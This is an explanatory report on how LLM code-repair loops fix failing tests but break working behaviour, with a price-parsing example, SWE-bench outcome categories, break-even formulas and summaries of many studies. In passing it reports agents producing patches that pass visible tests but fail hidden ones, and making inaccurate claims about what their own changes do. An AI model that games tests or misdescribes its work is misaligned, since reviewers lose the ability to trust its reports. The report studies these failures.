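# Regressions in LLM code repair: how fixing failing tests breaks interfaces and working behaviour

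## How a code repair loop works and what counts as a regression

Automated program repair uses software to fix defects in other software. In its current form, a large language model reads a faulty program and writes a changed version. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers 63 such systems, 28 of which call the model several times for one bug. Many of these use a repair loop, in which they run the program's tests, give the model the result, let it edit the program, and run the tests again. A test here is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and checks the output.

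An edit that makes a failing test pass can also cause a regression, meaning behaviour that was correct before the edit and is wrong after it.

### A small program with one failing test

The Python module below reads a price list. Each line holds a product name and a price, separated by a semicolon.

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text)

def load_rows(lines):
    rows = []
    for line in lines:
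        name, text = line.split(";")
        try:
            price = parse_price(text)
        except ValueError:
            continue
        rows.append((name, price))
    return rows

def cart_total(rows):
    return sum(price for name, price in rows)

def average_price(rows):
    return cart_total(rows) / len(rows)
```

`parse_price` returns a number. It raises `ValueError`, Python's standard error for a value that a function cannot use, on malformed text such as "n/a". `load_rows` relies on that error to skip lines with malformed prices. `cart_total` adds the prices, and `average_price` divides the total by the number of rows.

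The module has ten tests, and nine pass. The tenth expects `parse_price("1,200")` to return 1200.0, but Python's `float` does not accept commas, so the call raises `ValueError`. None of the tests calls `average_price` on a file with a malformed line.

The loop begins with a run of these tests, which yields a failure report, the text that the model gets after a failed run. Shortened a little, it might look like this:

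```
FAILED test_prices.py::test_thousands_separator
test_prices.py:31: assert parse_price("1,200") == 1200.0
prices.py:2: return float(text)
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,200'
```

The test failure report gives the test's name, the expected value, the error, and the stack trace, which is the chain of calls that led to the error. A user's bug report is less specific and may be a sentence or two about a price missing from the total, with no test or line number.

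Next comes the edit. One changed line is enough:

```diff
-    return float(text)
+    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The new version removes the comma before the conversion, and all ten tests pass. "n/a" still raises `ValueError`, so `load_rows` still skips that line. The fix is correct only if commas in this list always separate thousands. In a list where "12,50" means twelve and a half, the new version would return 1250.0.

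The edit format determines how much text the model must write to make this repair. With a search/replace edit, the model writes the passage to be replaced (here `return float(text)`) and its replacement, and the rest of the file stays the same. With a whole-file edit, the model writes out the entire file again, which is nineteen lines here and perhaps thousands in a real project, and it can change any of them. Changing more code than the repair requires is called over-editing.

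The interface of a function or module consists of the name, parameters, return values, exceptions and side effects that other code relies on. For `parse_price`, this includes the `ValueError`, even though callers never see it when all prices are valid. A breaking change is an edit to an interface that can make existing callers fail, such as stopping `parse_price` from raising that error. Before editing the function, an engineer or an agent can do an impact analysis, which means working out which functions and tests depend on the code about to change. Nearly everything here depends on `parse_price`, since `load_rows` calls it and the other two functions work on the rows that `load_rows` returns.

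### Running the tests again and deciding to stop

After the edit, the loop runs the tests again. In the simplest designs, a script then decides whether to continue. ChatRepair, a 2024 system that the survey describes, asks GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a patch, runs the full test suite, and sends the model the exact failing assertions and the faulty lines, for up to five further rounds. The model only writes the patches. ChatRepair fixed 162 of 337 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java defects, at about $0.42 per bug. In an agent, the model also chooses each action, such as searching the code, editing a file or running a test, and decides when the work is finished.

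That decision is harder than it looks in the price example, because passing the tests at hand may not be enough. The model can see or run visible tests while repairing, but evaluators keep hidden tests back to judge the result. When a patch passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, researchers call it test overfitting. An agent has to decide when to stop based on the visible tests, including any it wrote itself.

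Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later scored each distinct version with hidden tests. They define termination lag as the number of steps from the first correct patch to the end of the run. Among runs that reached a correct patch at any point, the first edit was already correct in 82% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 80% for GPT-6 Luna on a set of Python tasks, and in 38% for Seed-OSS-36B on a harder set. For GPT-6 Luna, the median first correct patch came at step 9, and the median lag in successful runs was 6 steps. Across the settings, agents spent 48–63% of the steps after the first correct patch on verification, such as running tests and writing new checks.

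Most of that effort did no harm, but in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the final patch was wrong. Stopping at the first correct patch would have prevented this, but the agents would have needed the hidden tests to know when they had reached it.

A rule that an agent can follow has to use the tests it runs itself. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tried several on recorded runs. Their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, issued 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and in one of the two agent frameworks it then submitted the patch it already had in 80–87% of these runs. Stopping once the tests had passed twice on an unchanged patch saved 23% of the cost in a fresh set of 386 runs and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. The result was too imprecise to rule out a loss larger than the two points they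 had set as tolerable. They also split the effect of any such rule on the share of solved tasks into three factors:

ΔQ = −*r* · *u* · *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed the patch afterwards if not stopped. *δ* is the net gain from those changes, meaning the share that turn a wrong patch right minus the share that turn a right patch wrong. When *δ* is positive, stopping early loses more repairs than it prevents breakages. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative, so stopping early helped.

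The same two outcomes are possible in every round of a loop. The repair rate is the chance that a round turns an incorrect program correct, and the damage rate is the chance that it turns a correct program incorrect. Both rates depend only on whether the program as a whole is correct, so the damage rate leaves out some regressions. For example, the price module is already incorrect because one test fails. An edit that fixed the comma but broke the average would leave the module incorrect, so it wouldn't count as a repair or as damage.

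### Sorting tests by what the correct fix does to them

Finding regressions in a program that was already faulty requires checking tests individually. The standard method comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task is based on a developer's change that the project accepted, and that resolved a reported issue and edited test files. *SWE-bench* runs all tests in the edited test files on the old code, then again with the developer's fix. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it. A pass-to-pass test passes before the fix and should still pass after it. Tests that fail after the developer's fix are not scored.

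If we treat the one-line change as the correct fix, the price module has one fail-to-pass test and nine pass-to-pass tests. The median SWE-bench task also has one fail-to-pass test, but has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

A patch resolves a task only if every test in both sets passes, and a test that is missing from the output counts as failed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a subset of 500 tasks that developers had screened for fairness, the agent sees neither set. They are hidden tests, although an agent can still run whatever tests the repository already holds. For patches that apply cleanly, Jimenez and colleagues distinguish six outcomes:

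| | All fail-to-pass tests pass | Some pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All pass-to-pass tests pass** | Resolved | Partially Resolved | No-Op |
| **At least one pass-to-pass test fails** | Breaking Resolved | Work in Progress | Regression |

Their label "Regression" covers only the bottom right cell, where the patch fixes nothing and breaks something. This report uses the word in its ordinary sense, so every patch in the bottom row has caused a regression. A "Breaking Resolved" patch makes the intended repair but breaks something else. Claude 2, a 2023 model, wrote single patches without running any tests. Of the 136 patches that made all fail-to-pass tests pass, 26 broke at least one pass-to-pass test.

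A single score for resolved tasks hides regressions, because a patch that fixes the issue but breaks existing behaviour scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues for reporting separately whether a patch fixes the issue and whether it breaks existing behaviour. There seems to be little reason not to, since the evaluation already runs both sets of tests.

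SWE-bench Verified is now less trusted as a measure of the best models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory. Both problems distort comparisons between models more than they affect the definitions, and many experiments on regressions still use the benchmark's tasks.

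### Broken tests and breaking patches

There are two ways to turn pass-to-pass test failures into a rate. One divides the number of broken tests by the number of pass-to-pass tests, with both counts summed over all patches. The other divides the number of patches that break at least one test by the total number of patches.

The share of tests broken can differ widely from the share of patches that break at least one test. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, which produced 86 patches. The patches broke 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests (6.08%), but 26 of the 86 patches (30.2%) broke at least one. Two patches caused 72% of the broken tests: one failed all 322 pass-to-pass tests for its task, and the other failed all 80 for its task. The other 24 patches that broke tests averaged about seven each.

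Alonso and colleagues prefer to measure the share of tests broken, because it distinguishes a patch that breaks one test from a patch that breaks hundreds. That distinction is useful, but the number of failing tests is a crude measure of harm. A misspelt import can fail every test in a file and takes a minute to find, while a wrong invoice total may fail one test or none. The share of patches that break at least one test is more relevant to someone deciding whether to accept an agent's patch. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a numerical computing framework, reports this share as 16.1% for Claude 4.7 and 36.7% for Codex 5.4. The share of tests broken and the share of breaking patches can move in opposite directions. When Alonso and colleagues gave their agent a map of the tests at risk, the first fell to 1.82%, but the second rose from 30% (26 of 86) to 34% (25 of 74). There were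 fewer patches with the map because the agent more often submitted none, and both rates exclude those tasks.

Either way, the count depends on which tests run. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developer's original change modified, so it misses damage that only other test files would reveal. Even a full run of the old tests can miss a regression. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents that work through chains of requests on one codebase, identified 1,329 places where an agent carried out a request but broke behaviour it had not been asked to change. In 78 of them, no test that protected the old behaviour failed, and the damage was found only because a new hidden test happened to exercise that behaviour. Similarly, in the price module, an edit that made `average_price` wrong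 only for files with a malformed line would break none of the nine pass-to-pass tests, and both rates would be zero.

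## When another round of repair makes a program worse

Whether another round of repair helps depends on the repair rate, the damage rate and the share of programs that are already correct. If nearly every program already works, even a model that seldom breaks working code can break more programs than it fixes.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before a round, *a* the repair rate and *b* the damage rate. The round turns a share (1 − *p*)*a* of all programs from incorrect to correct, and a share *pb* from correct to incorrect. Afterwards the share of correct programs is

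*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

The round helps on average when (1 − *p*)*a* is larger than *pb*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* < *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as *a* > *b* · *p*/(1 − *p*), which makes it easier to see how fast the requirement grows with *p*. When 75% of programs are correct, the repair rate must exceed three times the damage rate. At 95%, it must exceed nineteen times the damage rate, so a round with a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, is harmful even if it repairs every faulty program.

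Reitich measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems. One small model received a worked solution from another small model and solved the problem again.

| | Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solution | Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Repair rate | 39.5% (32 of 81) | 80.4% (263 of 327) |
| Damage rate | 27.2% (114 of 419) | 5.8% (10 of 173) |
| Break-even point | 59% | 93% |
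| Correct after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 started well above its break-even point and lost 16 points. Mistral started far below its own and gained 51.

For code, Reitich measured only how often revision broke working programs. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own short Python programs, all of which already passed their tests, and broke 28 (7.8%). When the prompt also contained material written by Mistral, it broke 100 (28.0%). The model, programs and tests were the same both times, so a damage rate applies only to a model with a particular prompt and set of tasks.

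The same condition applies to the tests of a single program. In an invented example, 95 tests pass and 5 fail, and a round of repair has a 60% chance of fixing each failing test and a 5% chance of breaking each passing one. The round is expected to fix 3 tests and break 4.75, a net loss of 1.75. The break-even pass rate is 0.60/0.65, or about 92%, and this program is already at 95%.

That average is the same whether tests break one at a time or all together, but the typical outcome differs. In the *TDAD* experiment, two patches caused most of the broken tests. If damage is similarly uneven across repair rounds, a typical round might break nothing while an occasional one breaks dozens of tests.

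If both rates stay the same from round to round, the break-even point is also where the loop ends up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula that, in the notation used here, reads

*p*ₜ = *p*\* − (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ (*p*\* − *p*₀), where *p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *p*₀ is the share correct at the start and *p*ₜ the share after *t* rounds. The share moves towards *p*\* from above or below, and the starting point affects only how far it moves. The formula fitted well when eight models answered the same questions again for five rounds, without outside feedback, on benchmarks that included short Python functions. If the damage rate is zero, *p*\* is 100% and the share can only rise.

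### Repairing code without test results

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured both rates in a repair loop without tests. The study used 20 competitive programming problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some incorrect. The median program was about 40 lines long. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, looked for bugs in each program and fixed what they found, and the changed program became the input for the next round.

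The models saw only the current program, without test results, a record of earlier edits or a statement of the problem it was meant to solve. Hidden tests, averaging 23 per problem, determined whether each version was correct.

Wang-Lin and colleagues ran the loop at two temperatures, where temperature controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so once the loop returns to an earlier version of the program, it will repeat forever. They stopped the run at that point. At temperature 0.7, they allowed up to 100 rounds. The table gives the rates per round, averaged over all rounds of the runs that began with a correct or an incorrect program.

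| Model | Starting program | Temperature | Search/replace: repair | Search/replace: damage | Whole-file: repair | Whole-file: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Correct | 0 | 6.2% | 29.3% | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| | Correct | 0.7 | 2.0% | 21.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| | Incorrect | 0 | 2.3% | 26.1% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| | Incorrect | 0.7 | 0.7% | 18.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct | 0 | 4.1% | 42.4% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
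| | Correct | 0.7 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| | Incorrect | 0 | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| | Incorrect | 0.7 | 0.0% | 39.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at temperature 0, rewriting whole files that began incorrect. In whole-file runs that began with correct programs at temperature 0, the damage rate was about four times the repair rate for Gemini and six times for Qwen, so Wang-Lin and colleagues understate the damage in those runs when they describe the two rates as similar for whole-file edits. The very low whole-file rates at temperature 0.7 probably reflect many late rounds in which the program had stopped changing.

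These figures also show why the break-even formula is only approximate. For Gemini's whole-file edits at temperature 0, the break-even point is 20% using the rates from runs that began correct, 58% using the rates from runs that began incorrect, and 38% using the repair rate from runs that began incorrect and the damage rate from runs that began correct. Reitich found the same problem in arithmetic, where the rates varied with problem difficulty. When the mix of difficulties changed, estimating the rates separately for each level cut the average prediction error from 7.1 to 3.8 points.

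Search/replace edits did more damage per round than whole-file edits in every row of the table. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a model making one small edit may have to compensate for it in a later round. They also suspect that a model tends to write a given program in one particular way. It produces that version when it rewrites the file, but when it edits someone else's version, it may treat an unfamiliar but correct line as a mistake.

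Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. The prompts also differed in more than format. The search/replace prompt asked the model to fix only the most important bug each time, while the whole-file prompt let it fix everything at once. Neither prompt gave the model a failing test, although repair loops usually do. The result suggests that repeated small edits without feedback are risky, but it is weak evidence about the format itself.

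Search/replace edits also led to more cycles, in which the model makes a change, undoes it and makes it again. One program computed the length of part of an address, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite edited the line like this:

```
start:          q *= l - k + 1;
after round 1:  q *= l - k;
after round 2:  q *= l - k + 1;
```

In both rounds, the model's explanation supported the version that its edit removed. Some cycles alternate between a correct and an incorrect program, so the result depends on whether the loop stops after an odd or even number of rounds.

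To find out what drives these edits, Wang-Lin and colleagues studied the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug and kept the programs for which it gave one answer more than 90% probability. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the programs the model judged buggy and subtracted the average over those it judged correct. Each difference is a steering vector, which researchers can add to a model's activations to strengthen a tendency or subtract to weaken it.

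Subtracting half of this vector at layer 22 stopped all editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect program was repaired. Adding half of it produced slightly more rounds of editing, but these often ended early because the model tried to replace code that was not in the file. How often the model edits therefore seems to depend on its internal estimate of whether a bug is present, which is often wrong. Lowering that estimate reduces repairs along with damage, so to keep the repairs and avoid the damage, the loop needs outside evidence of which programs are already correct.

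### Stopping when the tests pass

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran seven models released in 2024 and 2025, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on short Python tasks. After each failed attempt, the model received the error message and tried again, stopping once every test passed or after four repair rounds. All seven models improved on both benchmarks, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on the 164 problems of HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on 257 MBPP problems.

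The scores could not have gone down, because a loop that stops at success never edits a program that passes. The measured damage rate is therefore zero, and the change in each round is (1 − *p*)*a*, which cannot be negative. Arimbur also counted a problem as solved if any round had solved it, and used the same tests to guide the loop and to score it. Like the damage rate, this score leaves out harm to programs that were already failing. For example, on one HumanEval problem, Llama 4 Maverick went from a wrong answer to an undefined name, back to wrong answers twice, and finally to a program that did not finish in time, but the problem counts as unsolved throughout.

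Reitich illustrates the effect of the stopping rule with Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. When the model reviewed all its answers without help, the number correct fell from 191 to 183, so it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers let it revise only the wrong answers, the number correct rose to 195.

Arimbur's results therefore provide evidence about repair rates but almost none about damage. They are still encouraging, because in earlier experiments the weaker models from 2022 and 2023 often gained nothing. However, some of the improvement had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text had interfered with extracting its code on the first attempt.

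Arimbur also compared repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%), Qwen3 32B did equally well either way, and two larger Llama models did slightly better with repair. For Llama 3.3 70B the difference was four problems, but repair used less than half as many tokens. The two methods used different temperatures, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the error messages.

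Even without damage, the repair rate falls quickly. Llama 3.1 8B failed 54 HumanEval problems at first. It solved 10 of them in the first repair round, 4 of the remaining 44 in the second, and one in each of the last two. At the first round's rate of 19%, about 24 problems would have remained unsolved after four rounds, but 38 did. The model repairs the easier failures first and may be unable to repair those that remain, so a loop with no damage levels off well short of the 100% in the formula.

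The success of repair also depends on the kind of failure. The seven models Arimbur tested eventually produced a working program after about 77% of undefined-name errors, compared with about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer. The wording of the request had some effect too. Two rounds of repair added 12.2 points when the prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason through the error before writing code, compared with 6.7 points for the plain request, although the model's first attempts also varied between these runs.

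*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) likewise reports that gains were concentrated in the early repair attempts for GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Python and Java tasks. The first repair attempt accounted for 53% of the total gain in tests passed. Recovery depended mostly on the task. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed than if all of them had failed.

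Among the programs that never recovered, about 38% repeated the same wrong code for ten attempts. Showing the model all its earlier versions, a possible remedy for this repetition and for the cycles that Wang-Lin and colleagues saw, did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 points on the hardest benchmark. The share of unrecovered programs that repeated the same code was also higher with the full history, at about 49%.

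More rounds can still help some models. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to ten attempts at the 32 programming problems they had failed most often, with several hundred test cases per problem. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept improving over the rounds and did much better than the two non-reasoning models. This loop also stopped at the first success.

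### Regressions in programs that still fail

A repair loop that stops once every check passes can keep breaking working code while any check still fails. Detecting this requires following individual checks from round to round. Agyekum and Santos (2026) did so in *Does Fixing Break Security?* for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from configuration files. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for 458 tasks under various prompts and settings. A syntax validator and a security scanner reported errors, and the models had up to five rounds to repair them, stopping early if every check passed.

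Earlier studies of repair loops reported the best result so far, which cannot fall even when a later version is worse. Agyekum and Santos instead compared each version with the one before on 30 security checks, counting a regression whenever a check that had passed in one version failed in the next. They found at least one regression in 13.8% of 5,968 repair histories and in 24.8% of the individual rounds they could compare.

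One check can apply to several parts of a configuration, which complicates the count. Suppose a configuration has two encrypted storage buckets, and an edit leaves one of them unencrypted. The encryption check now passes for one bucket and fails for the other. A stricter count, which requires a check to pass everywhere before the edit and fail everywhere after it, excludes this case. By that count, only 3.3% of histories contain regressions.

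Agyekum and Santos consider the strict figure more defensible and attribute most of the difference to measurement artefacts. That seems too generous to the models, since an unencrypted bucket is a real loss of security. The inclusive count, however, is too harsh, because it also includes configurations in which one bucket passed and the other failed both before and after the edit. The true share probably lies between the two figures.

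The model changed 140 lines on average in rounds with a regression, compared with 54 in rounds without one. Agyekum and Santos classed 79% of the rounds with regressions as restructuring, meaning that the model added, removed or renamed whole blocks of the configuration while fixing an error, and lost security settings from the earlier version in the process. Large edits may not be the whole cause, because harder errors may both need larger edits and be riskier to fix.

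By the inclusive count, 36.6% of broken checks passed again later, usually in the next round. In 28.5% of all histories, at least one check alternated between passing and failing, much like the cycles in the C++ programs.

The average pass rate rose from 73.2% before any repair to 83.1% after three rounds and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Agyekum and Santos therefore recommend stopping after three rounds. The early levelling-off supports that advice better than the final dip, because the last two averages cover different sets of configurations (1,393 and 1,029). Configurations that passed every check had left the loop, and those that remained may have been harder.

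### Revising work that already runs

In some tasks the checks never all pass, so a repair loop has no natural place to stop. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) studied one such task with seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A writer model found a dataset, wrote scripts to clean and analyse it, and wrote a short paper about the results. A grader model scored the project on a 26-item rubric and commented on each item. The writer then revised the project twice, regardless of its score.

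Revision raised the average score from 59% to 76%, with most of the gain in the first revision. Of the 182 combinations of a writer and a rubric item, the score rose for 146 and fell for 7. Falls were more common among single runs, where 16 of the 147 ended with a lower score than they began with. Some of those falls may be noise, because scores from the same grader for the same project differed by almost 4 points on average.

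Whether a project runs is a firmer measure, and it shows the damage more clearly. Of 294 revisions, 214 began with a project whose scripts and paper all ran without error, and 26 of those broke it, a damage rate of 12%. Alexander's totals imply that 35 of the other 80 revisions repaired a broken project, a repair rate of 44%. These rates give a break-even point of 78%. The share of working projects rose from 73% to 79%, so another round at the same rates would have gained nothing on average. But the models differed widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 17 working projects out of 21 to 12, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 11 to 20.

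Alexander also had the writers revise the same first submissions without scores, comments or a report of what had failed to run. Without this feedback, they repaired fewer broken projects but also broke fewer working ones. About 80% of the projects ran at the end, almost the same as with feedback, although feedback did lead to better scores.

Most of the damage came from unfinished work. In 24 of the 26 revisions that broke a project, the writer ran out of time or tool calls before ending the session. When writers ended the session themselves, they broke only 2 of 115 working projects. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash started with a project that scored 99% and had one critical comment, on the discussion section. It rewrote that section with a one-line script, which also corrupted two formatting commands. It then used its remaining tool calls trying to repair them and never rendered the paper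 again. The score fell to 89%.

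## What a failure report tells the model, what it omits and when it is wrong

In Alexander's experiment with data science projects, models given feedback repaired more broken projects than models without it, but they also broke more working ones. A failure report from a test run can have the same two effects, because it directs the model to a fault but contains almost nothing about the behaviour that already works.

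### The four lines of a report

The failure report for the price module's comma test has four lines: the test's name, the call and its expected value, the line of code where the error arose, and the error with the text that triggered it.

The lines describe a symptom and where it surfaced. From them, a model can easily infer the cause, which is that Python's `float` rejects commas, but not that `load_rows` also calls `parse_price` and relies on its `ValueError`. The lines also omit the nine passing tests and the average of a file with a malformed line, which no test covers.

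This alternative repair satisfies everything in the report:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    try:
        return float(text.replace(",", ""))
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0
```

Now `load_rows` keeps a line priced "n/a" and gives it a price of zero. The total stays the same, but the average falls. If no test checks how the module handles malformed lines, all ten tests pass.

A model that works only from the report has no stated reason to prefer the one-line fix to this one. Only the code of `load_rows` shows that `ValueError` must still be raised, and the model may not have read that code. Developers usually assume that everything outside the bug should stay as it is, and a model may have learned this assumption from their code, but it is not in the report.

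### Symptoms far from their cause

The comma report is unusually helpful because the program crashed at the faulty line. Suppose instead that `parse_price` handled commas by keeping only the text before the first one, so that "1,200" became 1.0. A test that adds a desk at "1,200" and a pen at "5" would fail like this:

```
FAILED test_prices.py::test_cart_total
test_prices.py:18: assert cart_total(rows) == 1205.0
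AssertionError: assert 6.0 == 1205.0
```

The only function in this report is `cart_total`, which is correct. `parse_price` does not appear at all.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain the difference between crashes and assertion failures with an older model of how faults become visible. The program must execute the faulty line, the line must corrupt some value (infection), and the corrupted value must reach the output (propagation). A crash usually happens near the point of infection. An assertion failure appears only after propagation, and its stack trace ends at the test's assertion wherever the fault is.

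They also express the difference in bits. Let *L* be the faulty line and *H*(*L*) the uncertainty about which line it is. With 32 equally likely lines, *H*(*L*) is 5 bits, because five yes-or-no questions can single out one of them. A piece of feedback *o* reduces the uncertainty by

*I*(*L*; *o*) = *H*(*L*) − *H*(*L* | *o*)

Now compare three kinds of feedback on the same failed test: the bare verdict *b* (pass or fail), the returned value *y*, and the full trace *τ* of every variable during the run. Anyone who has the trace can read off the returned value, and anyone who has the returned value and the expected one can work out the verdict. Each step can lose information about the fault but never add any, so

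*I*(*L*; *b*) ≤ *I*(*L*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*L*; *τ*)

A pass/fail verdict gives the model at most one bit of information, and usually far less. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is correct, testing one gives the model about 0.011 bits on average. A failure rules out only that edit, which removes 0.0014 of the roughly 10 bits of uncertainty.

The inequality limits what a model could learn from feedback, but a model may learn less than the limit allows. To see whether traces help in practice, Adnan and Kuhn ran four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, through a repair loop with ordinary error messages. After five repair rounds, assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, 93% on the competitive programming problems of LiveCodeBench, and all 40 on HumanEval.

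The researchers then reran the tasks that had ended in an assertion failure. This time, when an assertion failed on a visible test, the model also received its program with each variable's value written beside the line that set it. As a control, the models made six fresh attempts at each task without feedback.

On BigCodeBench, repair with traces fixed 299 of 1,014 tasks, and fresh attempts fixed 227. The first figure is 29.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%. On LiveCodeBench, fresh attempts did slightly better, fixing 29 of 449 tasks against 22. The loop could not provide traces for LiveCodeBench's hidden tests, but traces made almost no difference on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that the LiveCodeBench programs more often used the wrong algorithm, in which case a trace accurately records the steps of that algorithm. They did not classify the failures to check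 this.

The traces did change how the models edited, leading to more repairs but no fewer regressions. With error messages alone, 28% of the BigCodeBench revisions were identical to the program that had just failed, and traces cut this to 8%. The share of revisions that made more tests pass rose from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench and from 12% to 24% on HumanEval. But the share that made fewer tests pass stayed at 7% on BigCodeBench and rose from 11% to 14% on HumanEval.

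### When extra detail distracts

Giving the models a trace for every failing visible test, instead of only the first, reduced the number of repairs on BigCodeBench from 299 to 261. Parasaram, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Fact Selection Problem in LLM-Based Program Repair*, had found a similar effect with GPT-3.5 on bugs from real Python projects. They tried combinations of seven kinds of information, including the failing test, the error message, the values of variables and the text of the user's bug report. Each kind helped fix some bugs, but on a set of 157 bugs, GPT-3.5 fixed 12 fewer when given all seven than when given the best subset.

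One of the bugs was in `read_json`, a function in the data analysis library pandas. When the caller did not choose a text encoding, the function used the computer's default instead of UTF-8. Given only the function, GPT-3.5 never fixed the bug in 15 attempts, probably because nothing in the code looks wrong. With all the information, four attempts passed the tests, but two of those made UTF-8 the only possible encoding, which would break any caller that chooses another. With only the function, the variables' values and the user's report, 12 attempts passed and 11 of those were correct. The user had explained the cause in the report, and the other material seems to have made the model less likely to use that explanation.

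*SWE-bench* and similar benchmarks give agents a user's bug report instead of a test's output, and these reports often omit the fault's location. *Inquest* (2026), a study of how agents find faulty code, found that 49% of the reports in its benchmark named no file that the fix changed, and only 30% contained a stack trace. The share that named no relevant file ranged from 22% for PDFBox, a Java project whose users usually paste a stack trace, to 72% for the programming language Groovy. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a set of 120 incidents in distributed systems, 75 reports had no usable stack trace from the project's own code. Nearly half of the incidents involved more than one faulty block, so Adnan and Kuhn's calculation, which assumes a single faulty line, is a simplification.

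An agent has to fill these gaps by reading the code, which it describes less accurately than the task. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked claims that coding agents made during their work. It found that 5.5% of claims about the task were faulty, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims about what the agent's own changes would do. The faulty claims usually misdescribed how real functions behaved and seldom referred to invented ones. Such misdescriptions are harder for a reviewer to notice than invented functions.

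Even accurate reports can mislead a model. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examined language models' failed attempts to repair regressions introduced by developers, and attributed 44% of the failures to a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the failing test was named `leftInputUnclosed`. The model blamed the line that closes the input and removed it or made it conditional, but the cause was elsewhere. In another 20% of the failures, the right fix needed information that was in neither the faulty method nor the error.

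### Test results, linter warnings and advice

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of feedback on the same faulty functions. Its 572 tasks came from HumanEval, CoderEval and SWE-bench Verified. The CoderEval functions depend on the project around them, and the SWE-bench tasks are 178 real bugs that can be fixed by changing one function. To get faulty code for the other tasks, Dai and colleagues altered correct solutions or collected a model's failed attempts.

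Five models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B) had one round to repair each function. They always received a description of what the function should do and some context from the project. The table gives the average share of functions that passed all tests after the repair.

| Feedback | All tasks | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
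| Mixed (test, compiler, minimal and expert) | 63.6% | 90.7% | 43.7% | 56.4% |
| Expert: advice from a model that saw the correct solution | 62.9% | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% |
| Test: failing inputs, errors and expected outputs | 57.9% | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% |
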